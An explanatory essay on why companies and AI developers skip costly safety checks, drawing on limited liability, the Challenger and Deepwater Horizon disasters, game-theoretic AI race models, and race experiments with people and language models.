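Testing did increase, from 84% of patients to 90%, which reduced the share who went untested by more than a third. Doctors were also more likely to report that they had made the decision alone (11.1%, up from 3.3%), though their patients did not report such a change. National testing rates stayed roughly flat over the same period, so a general trend probably doesn't explain the increase. But Krist and colleagues studied a single practice and could not establish that the lawsuit caused the increase.

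Fear of blame may have pushed these doctors in the predicted direction, but much less strongly than the rule implies. They had been trained to share the decision with patients and may have believed in doing so enough to accept the risk. The study had also given most of the patients a brochure or website about screening, which would have made the subject hard to avoid. Merenstein reported a much larger change, but unlike these doctors, he had faced trial. The questionnaires also could not record how the doctors described the test. A doctor who began presenting it more favourably could have persuaded more men to take it while they still believed they had decided for themselves.

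## How does an organisation skip a measure its own members favour?

The doctors at Merenstein's old practice could decide for themselves how to discuss a test with a patient. A larger organisation may release a product without a check that many of its members think is worthwhile. One possible reason is that the company would not pay for all the harm an accident causes, so it can benefit from skipping the check even if most of its staff would rather run it.

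### When the company bears only part of the loss

The release example assumed that the company pays the full $200 million if there is an accident. But most companies have limited liability, so their owners can lose only what they invested. Suppose the company has only $50 million to lose. The check still costs $1 million and lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point, but it now saves the company only $0.5 million in expectation. A company that counts only its own losses therefore skips the check.

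The other $1.5 million of the expected benefit would go to people the company could not afford to compensate. Their loss is an external cost, meaning harm to people other than those who decide and profit. A rich company can also impose external costs if its victims cannot prove what harmed them, or if each loses too little to sue. In the release example, the check pays for itself only if the company expects to bear at least half of the accident's cost.

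The cap on the company's losses matters more as the possible accident gets larger.

| Cost of the accident | Expected benefit of the check to everyone | Expected benefit to a company with $50 million to lose |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| $200 million | $2 million | $0.5 million |
| $20 billion | $200 million | $0.5 million |

In the last row, the check is worth 200 times what it costs, but the company still has no financial reason to run it. Very large companies face the same problem with catastrophes. Suppose a company worth $500 billion could spend $1 billion to remove a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe costing $50 trillion. The measure would save everyone together an expected $50 billion, but the company only $0.5 billion.

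*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to an extreme case. A company cannot lose more than everything it has, so in purely financial terms the end of the world is no worse for it than bankruptcy. The essay describes a company that must either accept a 10% chance of destroying the world or lose 20% of its market share for certain. If the company's value is proportional to its market share, the first option costs it an expected 10% of its value and the second costs 20%, so a company that cared only about money would choose the first.

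The owners and staff would die too, so perhaps nobody in the company wants to take that gamble. The example describes a financial incentive but doesn't show how often companies act on such incentives. Limited liability also does little to explain two of the best-documented cases of skipped precautions, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The American space agency, NASA, has no shareholders to protect, and the oil company BP ended up paying tens of billions of dollars. Both had a great deal to lose and went ahead despite warnings from their own staff or contractors.

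### How damage to Challenger's seals became acceptable

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, built the boosters in segments and sealed each joint between segments with two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup.

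The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces the history of these seals. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected any hot gas to reach the rings. When it did, they increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

| Date | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a test, the joint opened under pressure instead of closing | Thiokol kept the design, over the objections of NASA engineers |
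| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a main ring by 0.053 inches on the second flight | They left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Gas had eroded main rings in two joints | They approved the next flight "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion" |
| January 1985 | On the coldest flight so far, gas got past main rings and heated a backup ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but acceptable" |
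| April 1985 | A main ring in a nozzle joint had eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed | They imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |

The 1984 decision was based on a calculation that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches missing, so the safety margin was less than 6%. A year later, the ring in the nozzle joint eroded by almost twice the calculated maximum.

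Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, attributed that failure to a leak test whose air pressure was too low to reveal a faulty ring. NASA raised the pressure, but the stronger test could blow holes in the putty that protected the rings from hot gas. The share of flights with damage or leaks at the nozzle joints had already risen from 12% to 56% after an earlier increase in pressure, and it rose to 88% after this one. Mulloy and a Thiokol manager testified that they had known the test could contribute to the damage.

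The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a repeated departure from a safety standard because nothing has yet gone wrong. In a chapter of *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (NASA, 2006), she explains why the warnings did not seem alarming at the time. Some flights came back with little or no damage, which suggested that engineers had fixed the problem. The worst damage seemed to come from unusual circumstances that were unlikely to recur. Minor damage became so common that engineers took it as a sign that the boosters were working as predicted.

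The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette. A player who spins the cylinder of a six-shooter before each turn has a 40% chance of surviving five turns, and the sixth is as dangerous as the first. A run of successful launches is some evidence that the risk is not enormous, but a flight that returns with a burned seal also shows that the design does not work as intended.

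A standard can also drift if people compare each decision with the previous one. Suppose the company in the release example normally runs its check, and each release has a 1% chance of an accident. It then allows any shortcut that adds no more than half a percentage point to the risk of the previous release. After eight shortcuts that each add the full half point, the chance of an accident is 5% and the expected accident loss has risen from $2 million to $10 million, although every decision followed the rule.

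### The night before the launch

The forecast for Challenger's launch was about 26°F (−3°C). In 1985, Thiokol's engineers had tested how well a squeezed ring springs back when the metal around it moves. At 100°F it stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In a launch, the ring had to seal within a fraction of a second.

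On the evening of 27 January, the engineers presented their concerns to NASA in a telephone call that the Rogers Commission reconstructed from testimony. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53°F, the temperature on the coldest earlier flight. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy argued that the data did not change the existing case for flying.

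Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, continued to object. Boisjoly recalled that no engineer spoke in favour of launching. A senior vice president then told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend launching. When they rejoined the call, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up.

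Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that a booster was ready to fly. That night he felt he had to show the opposite, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." If the cold had given the launch a 10% chance of disaster, nobody could have proved that it would fail, because nine in ten such launches would have succeeded. In the release example, an engineer who had to prove that an accident was coming could never justify the check.

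AI companies have sometimes placed the burden of proof on those who would skip a safety measure. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Thiokol's engineers also had better evidence than they presented. One objection during the call was that gas had leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to matter. The managers compared only the flights with damaged rings, but the Rogers Commission included the undamaged flights too. It found problems with the seals on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four flights at 63°F or below. If seven of the 24 flights were picked at random, the chance that they would include the four coldest is about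 1 in 300.

All four cold flights took place after NASA had raised the pressure of the leak test on the joints between segments, so the higher pressure might also have contributed to their joint problems. The Commission's flight table lists 15 flights at the higher pressure. All four of the cold ones had problems at these joints, compared with two of the 11 warmer ones, which is still a strong pattern. Nobody could work out the exact risk at 26°F from these flights, because that was far colder than any earlier flight, but that uncertainty was itself a good reason to wait.

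### A flawed process or a shared belief?

The Rogers Commission put much of the blame on how NASA made the decision. Senior officials in the launch chain never heard that Thiokol's engineers had objected to the launch, and the launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched if he had known. The commission also reported that nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the call.

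The Rogers Commission also emphasised the pressure on NASA to keep to its schedule. NASA was planning for 24 flights a year by 1990, although nine in 1985 had already strained its staff and equipment. The Commission concluded that commitments to customers "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns". It said more firmly that Thiokol's managers had changed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer. The senior vice president who had spoken to Lund disputed this, saying that NASA's comments had made little difference to him.

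Vaughan attributes the decision to beliefs that had developed over years. Every shuttle flight had some technical anomalies, so another one did not stand out. NASA did stop flights for dangers it recognised, such as a cracked fuel duct, which suggests that managers were not knowingly risking the crew's lives. In her view, they had followed the procedures for accepting damage to the seals and took this as assurance that the shuttle was safe. She thinks the schedule mattered too, mainly because it left no time to investigate problems that seemed minor.

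An earlier meeting supports Vaughan's view. In August 1985, managers from Thiokol and Marshall gave NASA headquarters a detailed history of the damage and advised that it was safe to keep flying. The Rogers Commission thought this history should have led NASA to fix the problem before the next flight. Headquarters had the information and the flights continued, so better communication might not have been enough to stop the launch in January. Thomas testified that he would have stopped it, but this is weak evidence because he already knew how the flight had ended.

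However, managers had not followed all the procedures. NASA's rules required Marshall to report the launch constraint to a higher level, and it did not. By Lund's account, reversing the burden of proof on the last night also broke with normal practice. The most plausible explanation combines the two accounts: years of accepted damage made the engineers' warning seem weaker than it was, and a poor process made it easy to overrule.

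NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after a piece of insulating foam struck its wing during launch. Foam had damaged the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles since the first flight in 1981, and NASA had always treated this as a maintenance problem. Vaughan found no series of memos expressing concern like the one before Challenger. Encouraging engineers to speak up would not have helped much if they already saw the damage as normal.

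### Small savings that add up at Deepwater Horizon

The dispute at Challenger concerned a single hazard, but on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, different people made separate decisions that together produced a much larger risk. In April 2010, oil and gas burst from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and the rig exploded, killing 11 people. The well leaked 4.9 million barrels of oil into the sea, according to Mother Jones' *Oil Spill Commission Report* (2011). BP operated the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton supplied the cement meant to seal the well. BP had publicly prided itself on its commitment to safety, as an MIT Sloan case study (2024) notes.

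President Obama set up the National Oil Spill Commission to investigate. It listed decisions that had increased the risk while potentially saving time, including these:

- BP did not wait for more of the devices that hold the pipe in the centre of the hole so that cement can spread evenly around it.
- Halliburton, and perhaps BP, did not wait for the results of tests on whether the cement mixture was stable.
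- BP did not run a test that could have revealed gaps in the finished cement.
- Staff on the rig did not investigate further when a pressure test of the seal gave puzzling results.

About the first of these, a BP engineer wrote, "who cares, it's done, end of story, [we] will probably be fine".

A small calculation shows how such decisions can combine. Suppose a $200 million accident can happen only if four independent safeguards all fail, and each fails 10% of the time. The chance of an accident is then 1 in 10,000. Each safeguard belongs to a different team, which can save $100,000 by using a cheaper version that fails 30% of the time. If a team assumes that the other three safeguards are still at full strength, it calculates that the cheaper version would add only $40,000 to the expected accident loss, so the switch looks worthwhile.

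If all four teams reason this way, they save $400,000 between them but raise the chance of an accident to 0.81%, which adds $1.6 million to the expected loss. No team chose that risk or would have approved it. To prevent it, someone has to keep track of all four safeguards and refuse a saving that looks reasonable on its own.

Legal Planet's *Plenty of Blame to Go Around* (2011) quotes the Commission's conclusion that the companies' decision-making at Macondo did not ensure that staff fully considered the risks of saving time and money. Federal regulations also did not specify how to carry out the pressure test or what counted as passing it, according to ABC13's *Commission releases key findings of BP oil spill investigation*.

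The staff also missed a warning that some valves near the bottom of the well had probably failed to close. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) found that the evidence was available before the blowout, but nobody acted on it.

The Commission wrote that many of the decisions clearly saved the companies time and money, "whether purposeful or not", and that choosing a cheaper or quicker option was not inherently wrong. A few months earlier, it had reported no evidence that workers cut corners to save money. International Business Times' *BP, firms made risky decisions before spill* reports that, after criticism, the Commission explained that it had not meant that the companies never sacrificed safety for money.

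A congressional committee was harsher, writing in a letter that BP appeared to have made several risky choices for economic reasons, despite warnings from its own staff and contractors. The committee sent the letter before the Commission had finished its work, and Oil Change International, which quotes it in *Time after time it appears that BP made decisions*, campaigns against fossil fuels. Saving money is also weak evidence of a financial motive, since most shortcuts save money whatever the reason for them.

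Another weakness of the list is that nobody can judge it fairly without knowing how many similar wells had equally long lists and stayed under control. The tsunami estimate at Fukushima has the same problem. The head of the American Petroleum Institute called the disaster an exception in an industry that had drilled more than 42,000 wells in the Gulf, according to KUNC's *Panel Spreads Blame for BP Oil Rig Explosion* (2011). But the average across all those wells is a poor guide to the risk at a deepwater well where several safeguards were weak at once.

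### Dissent inside AI companies

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* suggests several ways an AI company could, without anyone planning it, take a risk that almost all its employees would reject if they understood it and could act together.

The company might hire people who underestimate the risk. Suppose 80 of 100 engineers correctly believe that the check in the release example is worth its cost, but the company's staff all come from the other 20. Everyone at the company will sincerely oppose the check. Even if they are responsible people, their views will not be representative of informed opinion.

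Employees who see the danger might decide that objecting is pointless. If one refuses to work on a release, the company can replace her with someone who will do it. She loses her job, and the release still goes ahead. If many employees refused together, they might stop it, but each would need to trust the others to do the same. According to the essay, even one refusal has some effect, because a replacement takes time to find and is probably less skilled.

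Information might also be divided between teams. If three teams each know one of the three facts needed to recognise a danger, and they rarely talk, nobody objects. Something similar happened before Challenger's launch, when engineers objected because of the cold and the launch director did not know that they had.

The essay offers these as ways it could happen and does not claim that they are the main influences on real companies. It allows that life inside AI companies might, on balance, make them more responsible. The replies beneath the essay offer some evidence, though only in the form of personal impressions.

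The most detailed reply is from leogao, a commenter who writes as an OpenAI employee. He calls selective hiring "very real" but says it is mostly self-selection. He says many people who worry that AI could cause human extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and others leave because of the stress. He guesses that the vast majority of those who remain do not take the danger seriously. He agrees that teams fail to talk to each other, but thinks this is normal in a large company and probably explains little about who worries.

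He also doubts that OpenAI fires people for caring about extinction. He knows of only one arguable case, and its circumstances were complicated. He says most of the worried people who left had felt sidelined or unhappy. Employees are more likely to get promotions and resources for work that is obviously useful to the company, so safety research gets more support if it also improves the models or prevents an embarrassing failure in a current product. A manager who wants to spend $1 million on preventing a rare accident therefore has a weaker case, even if nobody objects to safety.

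His account is useful because he describes the company from the inside, but it is one person's view, and he presents much of it as a guess. He may also underestimate how much the company keeps from its staff, since an employee cannot easily notice what he hasn't been told. Another commenter disputes his claim that such indifference is normal, arguing that OpenAI once had many people with strong views on safety and that their departure suggests the company filtered them out.

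A third commenter suggests that many employees accept the risk because they think a less responsible company would gain power if theirs went bankrupt. These employees may sincerely support a risky release. The commenter considers this reason, which the essay leaves out, at least as important as the ones it gives, and is unsure how often the belief is mistaken. But employees at several companies seem to believe that their own would use its power better than its rivals, and they cannot all be right.

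These explanations predict different things about employees. If the problem is that each team knows only some of the facts, employees should change their minds when someone puts the facts together. If employees feel replaceable, they should already favour the check in private and be more willing to say so when others will join them. Employees who fear a worse rival might agree with every estimate of the risk and still want to release on time. If the company has selected people who underestimate the danger, those who turned down a job there or quit should be more worried than those who stayed.

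Another commenter proposes asking how many employees who voiced a serious disagreement still work at the company two years later. A low number would be hard to interpret without knowing the company's ordinary turnover and why people left. The company's records would look the same whether someone resigned in protest, left after their team lost its budget or found a better-paid job.

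## What does competition between AI developers add?

A company that would pay the whole cost of an accident may still skip a worthwhile check if a rival would benefit from the delay. Suppose two firms in the release example are about to release similar models. The check gives each firm its usual net gain of $1 million. But a firm that delays alone has a 5% chance of losing a $40 million lead to its rival. On average, the firm loses $2 million this way and the rival gains the same amount. The table shows what each firm gains or loses compared with both skipping the check.

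| | The rival skips the check | The rival runs the check |
|---|---|---|
| The firm skips the check | Firm $0, rival $0 | Firm +$2 million, rival −$1 million |
| The firm runs the check | Firm −$1 million, rival +$2 million | Firm +$1 million, rival +$1 million |

If the rival skips the check, the firm loses $1 million by running it. If the rival runs it, the firm gains $1 million by running it too, but $2 million by skipping it. Each firm therefore does better by skipping the check, whatever the other does, even though each would be $1 million better off if both ran it than if both skipped it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises even though neither firm has misjudged the odds and neither manager is protecting her job. It doesn't depend on limited liability either, though that would make the check even less attractive.

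The dilemma depends on the rival gaining most of what the delayed firm loses. Suppose instead that most of the lost customers buy from neither firm, so the rival gains only $500,000 on average. If the rival runs the check, the firm gains $1 million by running it too and only $500,000 by skipping it. The firm should run the check if it expects the rival to, and skip it otherwise. If both firms promise to run the check, they only need to trust each other, whereas in the first version each would be tempted to break the promise.

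Firms that meet repeatedly may also keep running the check. With the original payoffs, suppose each firm runs the check until the other skips it, and then always skips. A firm that skips first gains an extra $1 million now but gives up $1 million on every later release. Skipping first loses money on average if, after each release, there is more than a 50% chance of another. But this works only if firms can see whether their rivals skip the check. If a firm discovers a skipped check one release late, that chance must be above 71%.

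### Races with more firms

Economists were modelling patent races by the 1970s, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman applied similar reasoning to AI in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) summarises that paper as showing how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) developed the idea into a model of how the number of firms affects the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, being first is enormously valuable, and an unsafe system could cause a catastrophe for everyone. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the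 firm down.

When Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues split the same total resources among more firms in their model, the firms put more into speed and less into safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. One intuition is that a firm's precautions matter only if its own system arrives first. With ten equal firms, each firm's safety work would make no difference nine times out of ten.

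Their most surprising result is that firms may keep racing even when they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches. A catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it might as well compete and hope to win.

Suppose, using invented figures, that AGI is worth $100 billion to the firm that builds it safely, and that a catastrophe costs every firm $60 billion. Each additional firm in the race reduces safety and so raises the chance of catastrophe.

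| Number of equal firms racing | Chance of catastrophe | Average result for each firm |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | +$68 billion |
| Two | 40% | +$6 billion |
| Three | 50% | −$13 billion |

With three firms in the race, each would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if one dropped out, the other two would continue, and the firm that left would still face a 40% chance of losing $60 billion, or $24 billion on average. Staying in costs it only $13 billion on average. In the full model, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found a similar critical number of firms, above which the race continues even though AGI has a negative expected value. The number also determines whether giving every firm more resources makes AGI safer or more dangerous.

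This could explain why some AI executives warn of disaster while investing billions of dollars in the technology, but other explanations fit equally well. An executive might believe her company will handle the danger better than its rivals, or she might not take her own warnings very seriously. The model shows that a sincere and well-informed executive could behave this way, but it contains no evidence that any do.

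To estimate how much difference a race makes, Gan modeled three companies competing for a prize, where a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three have at stake. In the model, the racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Limiting the computing power all three could use for research would stretch this to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

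However, the 18 months and the 75% are assumptions. Gan took them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at that speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of competition in the model makes them go that fast. The useful result is therefore the comparison between racing and the common rule, though it also depends on the scenario.

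Companies in Gan's model race because they want the prize and because they count only their own share of the harm their speed might cause. Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if the full-speed risk is 75%, and 69% if it is 25%. The contest accounts for less of the gap if the other cause is removed first, and averaging the two orders gives 65% and 44%, respectively. Competition matters in all these cases, but nobody can yet say with any precision how much of the danger it accounts for.

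The models also differ on what one cautious company can achieve. According to UChicago Harris, a company that convincingly commits to more safety should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave every company better off. In Gan's model, competitors slow down only partly, and one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to all.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found that the risk of disaster can sometimes keep firms from racing, even without any outside rule. In their model, two firms choose how fast to improve their systems while safety advances at a steady rate. If the better system gets ahead of safety, the firms share a risk of disaster. They race when that risk, the rate of safety progress and their current profits are all low. They hold back when all three are high, because they have more to lose and safety will catch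 up sooner. In between, either outcome is possible, much as in the version of the release example where each firm does what it expects the other to do.

Information about rivals can raise or lower the risk, depending on what companies learn. Armstrong and colleagues found that danger increases when teams know more about one another's capabilities, since a team that knows it is behind may take more risks to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can temporarily hide new capabilities, because a company can't be sure its rival is holding back. In Gan's model, companies that immediately published all their research findings would stop racing because none could get ahead. But real companies publish late or not at all, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

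### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also make a firm wait too long to release a product. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a product immediately or test it before release. An early release reveals whether the product is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. If the product is safe, the first firm to release keeps more than half of the market after the other enters.

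Suppose a safe product earns $100 million in each of two periods when it has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs its maker $500 million. Each product has a separate 20% chance of being unsafe, and testing always reveals the truth. The firm that goes first keeps 90% of the market. With the model's other assumptions, the firms can expect these profits:

| | The rival tests first | The rival releases early |
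|---|---|---|
| The firm tests first | $48 million | $22.4 million |
| The firm releases early | $53.6 million | $38 million |

Two firms can end up in a race where each does better by releasing early, whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if both tested first. Choi and colleagues found that this kind of race becomes more likely as the risks of the two products become more alike. Releasing first is worth most when the rival's product also turns out to be safe, because a rival with an unsafe product would have dropped out anyway. This may be relevant to AI companies, which build their models in similar ways.

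The opposite problem arises when testing is poor and a firm can learn more by watching its rival. Suppose testing reveals nothing, both products have the same flaw or neither does, and the chance of a flaw is 25%. The first firm to release keeps only 60% of the market. It loses $50 million on average in the first period, but both firms then know whether the product is safe, and the second period is worth a combined $75 million to them. The first firm gets $45 million of that, which doesn't cover its loss, while the firm that waited gets $30 million without risk. Each firm therefore waits for the other, although together they could have gained $25 million.

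An AI company might hold back a new product for this reason and look cautious, but the delay would not be evidence that it puts safety first. The argument also assumes that a dangerous product can be withdrawn before it does much more damage. If the first release could cause irreversible harm, there would be much less to gain from letting somebody try.

### Can safety win customers?

A company might also use safety to take business from its rivals. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled several businesses that all buy access to one company's AI model, such as travel agencies whose reputations suffer if their customer-service chatbots give bad legal advice. An agency that pays to prevent such mistakes lowers its own costs and can win customers from the others.

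Each business therefore generally invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Suppose two agencies offer services that are partial substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1). In Tsoy's equations, a small fall in one agency's costs is worth a third more to that agency than to the industry, because part of its gain comes at its competitor's expense.

Even so, competition may not produce enough safety. The industry's profit doesn't include harm to customers, so spending more than is best for the industry may still be too little for the public. Strong competition also reduces profits, which can give the businesses less reason to invest. And the company that supplies the model may spend too little, because it cannot charge the agencies for the full benefit of its safety work. The leading AI developers are more like the supplier than the travel agencies. Tsoy also excludes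 catastrophic risks.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that competition must lead to a race to the bottom. They cite self-driving cars as an industry in which safer companies have done better. Cruise, a leading American robotaxi company, lost its permit to operate driverless cars in California in 2023 after one of them dragged a pedestrian. Its owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the service. Waymo, which had expanded more cautiously, became the market leader.

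A competitive advantage from safety can reverse the result of the release example. Suppose a firm that has run the check can win $1.5 million of business from a rival that hasn't. If the rival skips the check, running it now leaves the firm $500,000 better off instead of $1 million worse off. If the rival runs it, the firm gains $1 million by running it too, but only $500,000 by skipping it. Both firms should then run the check, even if they distrust each other. Any advantage above $1 million would give the same result.

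But customers have to know which firm ran the check and believe that it worked. They can't learn this from accident records, because accidents are too rare. They might reward an impressive certificate instead, or buy the model that is released first. They may also care less about an accident that would mostly hurt other people.

Self-driving cars suit the argument unusually well because crashes happen often enough for people to compare companies, and everyone can see whose car was involved. Regulators also took away Cruise's permit, so customers were not the only ones who punished it. One failed company is weak evidence of a general pattern, especially in an industry where many companies ran out of money for other reasons.

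The commercial argument is therefore strongest for frequent failures that annoy or injure a company's own customers, such as a chatbot inventing refund policies, and weakest for rare accidents that mainly harm outsiders. A company could sincerely advertise its safety and deserve its reputation for everyday reliability, yet still have little commercial reason to pay for a check against a disaster.

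### A race in the laboratory

These models rest on assumptions about how firms respond to incentives. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment with real people. Participants, paired online, each acted for a company developing a new technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half.

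Unsafe also paid more in each round. If both players chose Safe, they earned one token each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned two each. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 tokens and the other earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 tokens, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

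Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Under these rules, a player could earn much more by choosing Unsafe once against an opponent who always chose Safe. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 tokens each. If one of them chose Unsafe once, she would win outright with only a 10% risk of a setback, and earn about 99 tokens on average. With a 60% maximum, she would earn about 103.

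Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how often those people chose Unsafe. But participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not significantly predict how often they did so. The large reward for a single Unsafe choice may be one reason the higher maximum risk made so little difference.

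The researchers added the 10% group after seeing some of these results. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than either of the other groups. But the groups played in different months and had different mixes of nationalities. South Africans, for example, made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. After the researchers accounted for nationality and other characteristics, the differences in risk no longer had a statistically significant effect.

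After seeing their predictions fail, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, leaving out the first round. Exploratory analysis like this is good for finding ideas, but it can easily turn up coincidences. If a researcher makes 20 independent comparisons where there is nothing to find, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% significance test. The experiment therefore needs to be repeated with the new prediction written down first.

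In the clearest pattern, people chose Unsafe more often after their rival had done so. Depending on the statistical model, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe choice. At the upper end, that would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. In the type of analysis registered in advance, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the link was less than half as strong and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

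The evidence about falling behind, the subject of the paper's title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was statistically significant in one of the two fullest models (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, however, those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. A player can also be ahead because she keeps choosing Unsafe, so it is hard to separate the effect of her position from that of her habits.

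The experiment had no group that played without a rival, so it can't show how much competition added. Players also risked only their own small earnings, while a real AI accident could harm people outside the race. The results support the idea that one company's shortcut encourages another's, as we would expect if firms run the check only as long as their rivals do. But they don't show that managers with a safety team, a board and a reputation would respond the same way.

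### The same race with language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, played the first five rounds of the same game. The seven models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

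Players also differed in how they responded to risk, which the averages don't show. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in 33% of rounds overall, but almost always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. People changed their behaviour much less. They showed no drop like the one in Fernández Domingos and Han's theoretical model, in which players gradually copy more successful strategies and the share of Unsafe choices falls from 98% when the maximum risk is 60% to 2% when it is 90%.

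Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five models, which offers a rough check on the claim that more competitors bring more risk. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano, did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily, but adding players also changed the payoffs, so these results don't isolate the effect of the number of competitors.

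The instructions affected the models' choices far more than the number of players did. Models whose imaginary executive was described as most willing to take risks chose Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often than those whose executive was described as most cautious. The models were following a description of a character, so this is not evidence that they favor risk themselves.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their detailed test of understanding on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. They describe all their findings as exploratory. A model's choices in this game are not evidence of how carefully its developer behaves, so ranking the companies by these scores would be a mistake.

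### A letter from inside the industry

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which treated the speed of AI development as a collective problem. They work where the decisions are made, so they can see pressures that an experiment with £2 prizes cannot reproduce. The letter is good evidence that many insiders believe it would be wise for their companies to slow down if they could all do so together. It is also evidence that some people who worry about the danger still work at these companies.

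A letter cannot prove that this belief is correct. Signers are self-selected, and their colleagues may disagree or may have kept quiet for fear of their employers. Signing is also much easier than delaying a product. An employee might sincerely support a slower pace for everyone and still vote to release on time when a rival is close behind. In the first version of the release example, both firms would sign a letter in favour of running the check and then skip it.

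Self-interest can also lead people to support common limits. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that companies may want industry-wide rules because they reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. The rules can still be a good idea, since both firms in the release example would benefit from one. But supporting a rule doesn't prove that a company is unusually concerned about the public, and a company could also blame its rivals for a shortcut it would have taken anyway.

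To find out whether competition changed a decision, an investigator would need to know what the company would have done without a rival. If the company's records showed that it repeatedly shortened its tests after learning of a competitor's launch date, but kept to its original schedule when no launch was near, competition would be a plausible cause. If it shortened them just as often when it was far ahead, the cause would more likely be something inside the company.

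## What have AI companies done when a safety measure was costly?

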